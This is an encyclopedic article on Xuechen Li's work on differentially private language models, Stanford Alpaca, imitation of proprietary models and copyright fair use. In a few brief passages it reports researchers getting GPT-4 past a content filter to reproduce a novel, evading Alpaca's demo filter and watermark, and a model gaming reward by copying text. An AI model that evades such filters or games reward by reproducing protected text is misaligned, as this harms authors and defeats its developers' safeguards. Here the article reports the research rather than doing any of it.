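# Xuechen Li's research on private language models, fair use and simulated human feedback

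## Xuechen Li's career and the Stanford Alpaca model

Xuechen Li is a machine-learning researcher who earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford University and then worked at xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Most of Li's published work concerns language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. From 2021, Li and co-authors looked for ways to train these models on private records without leaking them. In 2023, Li co-wrote "Foundation Models and Fair Use", a paper on copyright. The same year, Li helped build Stanford Alpaca, a cheap model that answers requests in ordinary language, and then AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, which use language models in place of human raters. Nearly all of this is joint work, and it is seldom possible to tell which ideas in a paper were Li's.

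### From Toronto to xAI

Li studied computer science, mathematics and statistics at the University of Toronto. Li's first notable project, in the last undergraduate year, was a numerical method, developed with collaborators, for computing gradients through stochastic differential equations, which describe systems that change partly at random. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each of a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and gradients are important in Li's later work on privacy. Li also wrote the first version of torchsde, a software library for solving stochastic differential equations, which reached a million downloads a month in 2023.

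Tatsunori Hashimoto and Carlos Guestrin supervised Li's doctorate at Stanford, and Meta supported it with a PhD fellowship in security and privacy. In a 2023 profile for the fellowship, Li wrote of developing methods to make machine-learning systems "trustworthy and safe", and named privacy-preserving machine learning and secure computation as the current focus. Elsewhere Li described a broader long-term aim of building general problem-solving AI and making it widely useful, with data, evaluation and the scaling of human supervision as the immediate subjects. Scaling supervision means using a limited amount of human judgement to oversee more of a model's output, since people cannot read and correct all of it. Li takes no position on the larger dangers of AI in either statement, and the profile mentions "safe" alongside privacy and security.

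Li joined xAI's technical team on about 26 February 2024. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), a court filing against Li, Li was among the company's first twenty or so engineers and helped to develop and train its chatbot, Grok. Caixin Global also dates the move to early 2024 in *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley's AI Race* (2025). Musk had started the company in 2023, and it entered the market that November, so Li was an early engineer and not a co-founder. Musk folded xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported.

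In August 2025 xAI sued Li, whom it identified as a 2024 Stanford computer science PhD, alleging that he had copied trade secrets about Grok to personal storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Li invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination in response to many of xAI's demands, and the latest court date given in the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* is a preliminary injunction hearing scheduled for 2 December 2025. A federal judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle the claims against Li.

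### How a language model becomes an assistant

Alpaca makes sense only against the usual way of building a chatbot, which has several stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, a program cuts a very large body of general text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training program computes the gradient of the average loss, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that loss, and repeats these steps through the rest of the text.

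A pretrained model has learned a great deal from its text but is awkward to use. It only continues documents, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions instead of an answer. Developers deal with this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs instructions with good answers, and training on it produces an instruction-following model. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers commonly count only the tokens of the answer.

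Somebody has to write those answers, which is slow and expensive. It is quicker to show a person two answers to the same instruction and ask which is better, and this pairwise feedback also carries something that a demonstration lacks, namely an example of the worse answer. A reward model turns the choices into scores. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to answer y on instruction x. In the standard set-up, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

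σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should prefer each one half the time. If one answer leads by one point, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Only the difference between two scores has meaning, so a score of 3 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good or bad.

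In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model writes answers to a batch of instructions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. Outside that range, its scores may no longer match what people prefer.

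OpenAI's labellers wrote demonstrations for GPT-3 and ranked several of the models' outputs against each other. Few university groups could pay for that work. Alpaca offered a way to avoid the cost of the demonstrations, and AlpacaFarm, a few months later, offered a way to avoid the cost of the comparisons.

### Stanford Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced the model in *Alpaca* on 13 March 2023. They wrote that instruction-following models made things up, repeated stereotypes and produced toxic text, and that academics could not study these faults properly because no easily accessible model came close to closed ones such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The announcement has eight authors: Rohan Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani, Tianyi Zhang, Yann Dubois, Li, Guestrin, Percy Liang and Hashimoto. The first five names carry an asterisk, which in this field usually means equal contribution,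 though the announcement does not define it. Li reports having started, jointly with labmates, the work that grew into Alpaca and AlpacaFarm.

The group needed a strong pretrained model and a good set of instructions with answers. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of pretrained models, and the group used the version with 7 billion parameters. For the data, they simplified an existing method called Self-Instruct, in which a language model writes the training examples. They began with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for Self-Instruct. They put examples of these pairs into a prompt for text-davinci-003 and had it write more instructions of the same kind, along with the answers. This gave them 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500.

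Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre processors and cost less than $100. The training used no reward model or RLHF. Any influence human labellers had on text-davinci-003 reached Alpaca indirectly, through the answers that model had written. Alpaca also picked up incidental features from those answers. For instance, its replies were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short.

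The five student authors tested the model by comparing its answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. The instructions came from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which covers tasks such as writing emails, social media and productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The group said they were surprised by the result and acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. With 179 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The judges had also built the model. Blinding guards against plain favouritism, but five students from one university are a narrow sample of users.

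They also reported failures. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as the capital in 1974. Alpaca seemed to hallucinate often, even compared with text-davinci-003, and could also write fluent misinformation on request.

Taori and colleagues published the data and the training recipe, and put up a public demo. They ruled out commercial use because LLaMA came under a non-commercial licence, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and they had not designed adequate safety measures. They also defended releasing anything at all, which people have since debated for many other open models. They granted that publishing the recipe would show everyone, including bad actors, that such a model was easy to make. But it would also alert people who might defend against misuse and give academics something to study, and they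 judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. They thought that also releasing the data and code added little danger, because the recipe was simple enough for others to recreate them.

That reasoning depends most on its first step, which rests on the group's judgement rather than measurement. The group's precautions applied mainly to the demo. A filter from OpenAI screened out harmful content, and a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, let others detect with some probability that a text came from Alpaca. The group acknowledged that users could get round both by training their own model, or by running Alpaca themselves if its weights (the trained parameters) became available.

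They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and wrote that it had mostly served its purpose of making the research accessible. The rest of the project stayed available. Stanford's code repository offers the dataset for non-commercial use, along with a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's parameters and LLaMA's that is useful only to someone who already has LLaMA. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) took the release as a sign that language models were reaching the point image generators had reached with Stable Diffusion, when anyone could experiment and development sped up.

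### What imitation copies

Alpaca had been trained to imitate text-davinci-003, and two months later a group at Berkeley studied how much such imitators acquire from the models they copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) named Alpaca as one example of the approach, but they trained their own models to imitate ChatGPT. They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and from LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of it was material that people had already posted online: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

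In another blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. The group then used tests with right answers, including MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many subjects, Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, and HumanEval, which tests programming. Broad imitation did not improve on the pretrained model's scores and lowered them on some tests. Using a larger pretrained model raised scores, but adding more imitation data did not.

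Their explanation was that imitation transfers style far more readily than knowledge. In one of their examples, ChatGPT and the imitator both explain the difference between two learning algorithms with an opening overview, a list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitator's is wrong throughout, but a reader who does not know the subject would have trouble telling them apart. Crowd workers had little time and often no expertise, so they missed confident, well-organised errors. The group had removed programming questions from the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

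This limits what the 90–89 result can support but does not refute it, since Gudibande and colleagues copied a different model and used different raters. A blind preference test on emails and social media posts measures how well answers read, and it is a poor guide to whether the smaller model knows as much as the larger one. Alpaca's Dar es Salaam error had already suggested this. Taori and colleagues had claimed only that the two models behaved similarly in a preliminary evaluation, and had listed more rigorous testing as the next step.

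The Berkeley group also found that a small model could learn a specific skill by imitation if the data concentrated on it. They made a second dataset by having ChatGPT produce 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten examples. A model trained on these improved sharply on that one test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. But with the methods of early 2023 and no more than 13 billion parameters, a model could not make up for weaker pretraining by copying a thousandth as much text. The group still thought imitation was a sensible way to avoid paying for human-written answers, provided the pretrained model was strong enough.

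Gudibande and colleagues also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judge the answers in place of the crowd workers. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, rising with the size of the pretrained model and staying fairly flat as imitation data increased. Like the crowd workers, GPT-4 often rated the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This result is more relevant to Li's next project than to Alpaca.

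## Fine-tuning language models on private data, 2021–2022

Li's work on privacy came before Alpaca and concerned fine-tuning on sensitive records, such as users' messages. This is risky because language models can repeat rare passages of their training text word for word. Researchers had already extracted 600 memorised examples from GPT-2, as Neel and Chang recount in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023).

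### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a training program produces. Write M(X) for the model that a program M produces from dataset X. The program makes random choices, so M(X) can come out differently each time. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record, and any set Y of possible outcomes,

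P(M(X) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ Y) + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ratio. Li's group set it to one divided by twice the number of training records, so it was below 1 in 120,000 for their classification datasets.

Their experiments used ε = 3 and ε = 8. Ignoring δ, one record can make an outcome at most about 20 times as likely at ε = 3 and about 2,981 times as likely at ε = 8. An attacker who starts out thinking a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data could, after studying the model, be at most 95% sure at ε = 3 and 99.97% sure at ε = 8. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore weak, although real attackers may learn much less than these limits allow. The guarantee also applies to one record at a time, so for someone who contributed ten records, ε is effectively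 ten times as large.

### How DP-SGD works, and why large models looked hopeless

DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a model with this guarantee. At each step the program draws a random batch, including each of the N records with probability B/N, so that the batch holds B records on average. It computes a separate gradient g for each record and multiplies it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is a fixed limit called the clipping norm. With C = 0.1, a gradient of length 0.5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.05 stays the same. The program adds up the clipped gradients, then adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. It divides the result by B and uses it to update the parameters.

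Clipping prevents any one record from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the multiplier σ depends on the number of steps and the sampling rate as well as on ε and δ. Li's group used a variant, DP-Adam, which feeds the same noisy gradient into the Adam optimiser.

The noise goes into every parameter. For a model with p parameters, the noise has a total length of about σC√p. The smallest GPT-2 has 125 million parameters, so √p is about 11,000. If σ were 1, the noise would be about 11,000C long, while 1,024 clipped gradients could add up to at most 1,024C, even if they all pointed the same way. Theorists had also proved that for convex problems (bowl-shaped loss), the error must grow with √p in the worst case. Many researchers took this to mean that private training suited small models, and some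 designed methods that updated fewer dimensions.

### Better settings and a better task

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Florian Tramèr, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that much of the performance loss in private training came from poorly chosen settings. They kept the standard algorithm and changed how they used it.

Developers normally fine-tune with small batches and a small learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The group tried various combinations on E2E, a dataset of more than 40,000 tables of restaurant facts, each paired with a written description. With the number of passes through the data fixed, the best private models needed both a large batch and a large learning rate, and the usual small values did considerably worse. After division by the batch size B, the noise in each coordinate has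 standard deviation σC/B. A larger batch size puts each record in a larger share of the updates and so requires a larger σ, but σ/B still falls. Larger batches also mean fewer updates, so each update has to move the parameters further.

The best clipping norm, C, was small enough to clip almost every gradient. Setting C well above the typical gradient length adds noise without preserving any more of the signal.

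The group also turned classification into a task of filling in a missing word, which RoBERTa, the model they used, had learned to do in pretraining. They added a phrase such as "It is ___" to the input and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" for the blank. The usual method puts a new, untrained layer on top of the pretrained model and trains it to output a category. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the group's change raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa from 86.1% to 91.9% at ε = 3.

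RoBERTa-large, with the same change, reached 93.0% on SST-2 at ε = 3 and 93.8% at ε = 8. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 86.4% and 87.0%. RGP, the best earlier private method, had reached 93.0% on SST-2 and 86.1% on MNLI at ε = 8, so the simpler approach did about as well at ε = 3, a much stricter guarantee. Because both methods are private, this comparison does not measure how much accuracy is lost by training privately.

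The E2E results do measure it, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of a generated text matches human-written references. All rows below use the smallest GPT-2.

| Method | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| LoRA | 58.2 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| Prefix-tuning | 47.8 | 49.3 | 68.8 |
| Training from scratch | 15.5 | 24.2 | 65.7 |

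When the group fine-tuned all the parameters, private training lowered the score by about eight points at ε = 3 and six at ε = 8. LoRA trains only about 150,000 added parameters, and prefix-tuning about 10 million. Yet LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at ε = 3 and about equally well at ε = 8, so the number of noisy dimensions did not decide the outcome. Pretraining mattered far more. When trained from scratch, the same network scored 65.7 without privacy and 24.2 at ε = 8.

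Larger pretrained models also did better on every task, even though the group had tuned the settings on the smallest model of each type. For conversation, they fine-tuned DialoGPT-medium on about 130,000 dialogue entries and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better). Perplexity was 17.6 at ε = 3, 16.8 at ε = 8 and 14.3 without privacy. The ε = 8 model did better than the non-private winner of an earlier competition, ConvAI2, which scored 17.5, though some of that lead probably came from DialoGPT's pretraining on Reddit conversations. Human raters gave the ε = 8 model 3.09 out of 5 and a non-private model 3.26, but with only 100 ratings for each, the margins of error overlap.

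To test whether private training prevented memorisation, Li and colleagues planted made-up restaurant records with random endings in the E2E data. They measured exposure, a score of how highly the model ranks the planted ending among the possible ones. A score near 17 meant that an attacker could probably extract the ending. When each planted record appeared ten times, exposure was 17.2 without privacy and 1.3 at ε = 3. The formal bound for ten copies is almost meaningless, since it allows a probability ratio of e^30, so the protection in this test was much stronger than the guarantee. The reported ε does not cover information leaked by trying out different settings on private data, which the group did on E2E before reusing nearly the same settings elsewhere.

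### Ghost clipping

DP-SGD also needs a lot of memory. Ordinary training needs only the total gradient of a batch, but clipping requires the length of each record's gradient. For GPT-2's embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, the gradients for ten records take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Li and colleagues devised ghost clipping, which finds each gradient's length without building the gradient.

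Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. At position t in the text, let a_t be the layer's input and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The software already has both after the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. For one example, the gradient for W is a sum over positions:

∇W = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ.

Its squared length is the sum of the squares of all its entries. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of positions t and u:

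‖∇W‖² = Σ_t Σ_u (a_t · a_u)(g_t · g_u).

The program therefore needs only dot products. It fills one table with the dot products of the inputs and another with those of the output gradients, then multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For a text of 256 tokens, the two 256 × 256 tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total. The embedding layer's full gradient for the same text would be a 50,000 × 768 matrix of 38.4 million numbers, about 290 times as many. This ratio shrinks as texts get longer, and at 1,024 tokens it is about 18, somewhat below the paper's figure of at least 22.

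The program adds up the squared lengths for all the layers to get the length of each example's whole gradient, and from that the factor by which to shrink it. It then multiplies each example's loss by its factor and runs a second backward pass, which yields the sum of the clipped gradients directly. Jaewoo Lee and Daniel Kifer had already used a second pass with layer-by-layer lengths. Ian Goodfellow had used the identity for inputs with a single position, and Li's group extended it to sequences.

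In their tests, ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a standard library for private training, and almost as little as ordinary training. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, Opacus could not process even one GPT-2-large example at a time, but ghost clipping could. Ghost clipping was also about 10% faster than Lee and Kifer's method. Its drawback is that it needs an extra backward pass.

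Li and collaborators later studied a variant called group-wise clipping in *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022). It gives each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own limit on gradient length. The program can then clip one layer's gradient without first computing the lengths for all the others, which in principle removes the need for a second pass. With limits C₁ to C_L, one record can shift the summed gradient by at most √(C₁² + … + C_L²), and this bound can be used to calculate how much noise the privacy guarantee requires.

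### Why extra dimensions did little harm

The good results with large models seemed to contradict the theory. Li, Daogao Liu and colleagues offered an explanation in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022). They showed that the number of parameters need not matter if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions. Li and Liu were equal first authors.

Their condition, restricted Lipschitz continuity, makes this exact. An ordinary Lipschitz condition puts one limit, G₀, on the length of the gradient. The restricted version has a whole series of limits, G₀ ≥ G₁ ≥ G₂ and so on. For each k there must be a fixed k-dimensional subspace such that the part of the gradient outside it never has length greater than G_k. If P_k is the projection onto that subspace, then

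‖(I − P_k)∇h(x)‖ ≤ G_k for every x.

When the limits fall quickly, a few directions account for nearly all of the gradient. Suppose that G_k ≤ G₀k^(−c) for some c greater than 1/2. Then, up to a constant factor, the expected excess loss on n training records is at most

G₀D · (√log(1/δ) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D bounds the distance from the starting point to the best solution. The number of parameters does not appear. With c = 1, for instance, eight times as many records reduce the bound to a quarter.

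The proof must account for the noise that DP-SGD adds in all the unimportant directions, which can move the parameters far. The researchers split the space into groups of directions, each about twice as large as the one before. The squared noise roughly doubles from one group to the next, so the total stays bounded only if the squared gradient limit more than halves each time, which requires c to exceed 1/2.

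They then looked for the same pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on SST-2. At ε = 8, the model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They collected gradients over 2,000 updates, found the main directions, and trained the model again using only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions. They still added noise to all 7 million dimensions. With 100 directions, the model performed as well as it had originally.

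This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The theorem assumes a convex loss, which a neural network does not have, and the experiment covered one model and one task. The importance of individual directions fell roughly as k^(−0.6), but G_k, which covers everything outside the first k directions together, can fall more slowly. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had not completely validated the condition. The 100 directions came from gradients without noise, so the experiment was a diagnosis and not a private training method.

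Later theory shows what can happen without such structure. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, studied a private method for linear regression on data spread evenly over all directions. When there are more parameters than records, any fixed amount of noise makes the error grow to infinity as the penalty on large coefficients shrinks towards zero, whereas the error stays finite without noise. The method is not DP-SGD, but the result shows that dimension can matter in private learning.

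### The objection to "public" pretraining

Li's private models all started from models that other developers had pretrained on web text without privacy protections. Tramèr, a co-author of the 2021 paper, soon questioned this practice. In *Position* (2022), he, Kamath and Carlini argued that publicly accessible text can still be sensitive and that calling the resulting models "private" is misleading.

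They described a fictional company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, and tells users that the model preserves their privacy. A user, Peter W., types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company has kept its promise, because the number came from the pretraining data, not the messages. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorised his number, which he had put in a report to the government years earlier. GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of a chat whose participants probably did not know that anyone had published it.

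Tramèr and colleagues argued that the harm does not occur only when information goes online, because a model can spread it far beyond its original setting. They compared this to the harm done by someone who collects scattered personal details and publishes them in one place. They also doubted that it would be enough for developers to explain more clearly which data the guarantee covers, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when there is only one kind of data. The two groups disagreed little on the main point, as Li and colleagues had warned that web text may contain personal information and had recommended more carefully selected public text for real applications.

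In their position paper, Tramèr and colleagues also questioned the benchmarks. Li's group, like others, had fine-tuned web-trained models on public datasets that resembled web text, and the results may not hold for data such as hospital records. In a revised version, Tramèr and colleagues cited later, more reassuring work in which publicly pretrained image models, fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays, came close to the best non-private results. That work did not include private training from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the pretraining helped. Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out that the best private models were too large to run on users' own devices, so users might have to send their data to a company's servers.

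### Private pretraining in 2025 and 2026

The most direct answer to the objection is to make the pretraining private too, which is much harder. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT-type models with up to 778 million parameters and worked out how best to allocate a fixed amount of computation. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. Beyond a certain point, more computation brings almost no improvement unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. They estimated that making the best use of a billion-parameter model would take data from a billion people, at an ε of about 10.

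This result is compatible with Li's finding that larger models do better, because the two concern different stages of training. Li's models had already learned the language before the noise was added, whereas these had to learn it from noisy gradients. McKenna and colleagues left open how private fine-tuning scales, but they confirmed the value of large batches.

In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team at Google (2025) built on these scaling laws to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model entirely with DP-SGD. At its release, it was the largest open-weight model pretrained with differential privacy. The average batch held about 518,000 sequences, about 500 times the default batch of 1,024 that Li's group used on E2E. The privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a document that spans several sequences or a fact that many web pages repeat.

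The VaultGemma team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some. Preventing memorisation is also relevant to copyright, the subject of Li's next major paper. However, VaultGemma was much less capable than the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. It scored 51.8% against 71.3% on ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, and 11.2% against 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The team judged it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

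VaultGemma's longer answers are also less accurate than Gemma 3's. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the models using FactScore, which estimates the share of claims in a text that are true. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%. Private training may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe.

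## Copyright and language models: "Foundation Models and Fair Use", 2023

A language model that repeats its training text can infringe copyright as well as expose private records. US copyright protects almost any original writing as soon as someone sets it down, so most of the text in a pretraining corpus is copyrighted. AI developers have long relied on fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a licence. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023) warned developers that "fair use is not guaranteed" when a model generates text, code or images.

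Peter Henderson and Li contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors were Dan Jurafsky, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Percy Liang and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor. When the draft was nearly final, Lemley became counsel in a lawsuit over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The same six people disclosed in a policy brief, *Foundation Models and Copyright Questions* (2023), that Lemley represented generative AI companies in some of the pending suits they discussed. Still, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, did not consider it advocacy for the industry. She noted that it did not treat all training as fair use, or every output short of an exact copy as lawful.

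"Foundation Models and Fair Use" mainly covers model outputs. Under its analysis, training a search engine or recommendation system on copyrighted books is probably fair use, because such a product serves a different purpose from the books and sells in a different market, but a chatbot can produce text that competes with its sources. The paper leaves liability for the training process and the trained parameters to other scholars.

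### The four factors

A US court weighs four factors when it judges a fair use defence. The first is the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, which means giving the original a new purpose or meaning. The second is the nature of the original, since creative work gets more protection than factual work and copyright does not cover facts. The third is how much of the original was used and how important that part was. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, including the market for adaptations. Courts have no fixed formula for combining the factors. In a dispute over university course readings, one federal judge weighted them at 25%, 5%, 30% and 40%, but only for that case.

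The law changed between the paper's first version, in March 2023, and its journal publication that September. In May, the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had made from another artist's photograph. In the September version, Henderson and colleagues wrote that the Court had greatly reduced the importance of transforming a work and now put more weight on the specific purpose of the use and whether it was commercial. They expected the ruling to have little effect on the fair use defence for training but to weaken it for outputs.

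Two of the paper's cases show why counting shared words cannot settle whether a use is fair. Google scanned a large collection of books in full and let people search them. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that this was fair use, because searching a book differs from reading it and Google displayed only short snippets. In 2020, another appeals court ruled against the makers of *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a mixture of Star Trek and Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The overlap between the two texts is only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the court found that the new book had taken the heart of the original and could harm the market for adaptations. The new book also imitated Dr. Seuss's pictures, which a comparison of words can't detect.

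A safeguard that only measures overlap with copyrighted text will miss some infringement and block some lawful text. A short excerpt can infringe if it takes the heart of a work. *The Nation* lost in the Supreme Court in 1985 after printing 300 to 400 words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. But some copying is lawful. A parody has to borrow from its target, and a factual answer can draw on a copyrighted source if it does not copy the author's expression.

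### What the models reproduced

Henderson and colleagues tested how much copyrighted text existing models would reproduce. When they gave a range of language models short random excerpts from books, the models rarely continued with long copies. Popular books came out more easily. Several models reproduced the first page or two of Harry Potter novels, and OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, reproduced the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

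In a separate manual test, ChatGPT produced about 1,000 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* before it began to paraphrase. GPT-4 produced about 7,000 words, roughly a tenth of the novel, after the researchers got past what may have been a content filter. They suggested that the risk would grow as models became more capable unless developers took precautions, but two models and one very famous novel are weak evidence for a trend.

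They also tested three of OpenAI's Codex models on functions from the Linux kernel, whose licence sets conditions on reuse. Each model made ten attempts at each function, and the group kept the attempt closest to the original. That attempt overlapped with the original by more than 20% for fewer than 1% of functions. In those cases the average overlap was above 45%, although the plagiarism checker sometimes reported false positives. Copyright also protects code less strongly than fiction, because it does not cover purely functional parts.

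### Four safeguards and their weaknesses

Samuelson thought the most novel part of the paper was its discussion of technical safeguards. The group covered four kinds and recommended combining them, since each can fail.

Developers can filter a model's training data or its outputs. They can train only on text in the public domain or under a permissive licence, but there may not be enough of it to build a strong model. A dataset's licence may cover only the collection and not the works in it, and many open licences require a credit that models rarely give. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. Developers can also check outputs for matches with copyrighted text, but a filter that looks for identical wording misses translations and abridgements, and can miss slightly altered copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports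 that models can sometimes produce such altered copies when exact extraction fails.

Another approach, instance attribution, estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. A developer could then block any output that relies heavily on one source, or credit the sources it used. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the example, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation. Approximations that need less computation are often inaccurate for large neural networks.

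Differential privacy, the subject of Li's earlier work, limits how much any one record can influence a model. It protects copyrighted work less well when the training data contains duplicates, as "Foundation Models and Fair Use" shows with a hypothetical songwriting tool. The developer collects lyrics from many websites, so the same song appears repeatedly, and the training program treats each copy as a separate record. The guarantee weakens with every copy, just as it does for a person who contributes several records. Even at ε = 1, and ignoring δ, twenty copies of a song can make an outcome up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as it would be without them. The model can therefore memorize the song without violating its formal guarantee. In the example, it reproduces passages of the lyrics, and the lyricist sues a user who put them in a new song.

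Deleting exact duplicates solves only part of this problem, because websites may transcribe a song differently and reviews may quote its chorus. For the guarantee to protect the lyricist, one record would have to include every version of the song. Books raise a similar problem, because VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time and a novel can fill about a hundred sequences. The group also pointed out that nobody had worked out which value of ε would suit copyright.

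Human feedback, the last of the four mitigations, can make copying worse. If raters reward a model only for following instructions, a model asked for a whole novel would earn the highest reward by reproducing it. Henderson and colleagues suggested showing raters the closest copyrighted text and asking them to flag answers that were too similar, so that training would discourage such answers. They acknowledged that this offered no guarantee and that the reward might fail to capture what the raters meant.

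Later work suggests that such training is also fragile. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on books by particular authors. The models could then reproduce up to 60% of other books by those authors that were not in the fine-tuning data. This figure is a maximum, and the fine-tuning rewarded exact reproduction, so it does not describe ordinary use.

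### The case for a safe harbour

Because no safeguard removes the risk, Henderson and colleagues also wanted legal protection for developers who adopt strong enough safeguards. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields a website from liability for infringing material that its users upload, provided it meets conditions such as removing the material after a complaint. This protection, known as a safe harbour, may not cover text that a company's own model generates, so the group proposed that lawmakers extend it or create a similar one.

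"Foundation Models and Fair Use" argues that even a careful developer cannot trace the owner of every item in a huge corpus or know in advance what a court will consider fair use. Courts had already considered whether file-sharing services made a real effort to prevent infringement. The hard part is deciding how strong a safeguard must be. To prevent abuse, the paper proposes that legal protection for developers depend on the strength of their safeguards, but it sets no threshold. It also warns against filtering too much, as critics say YouTube's copyright system does.

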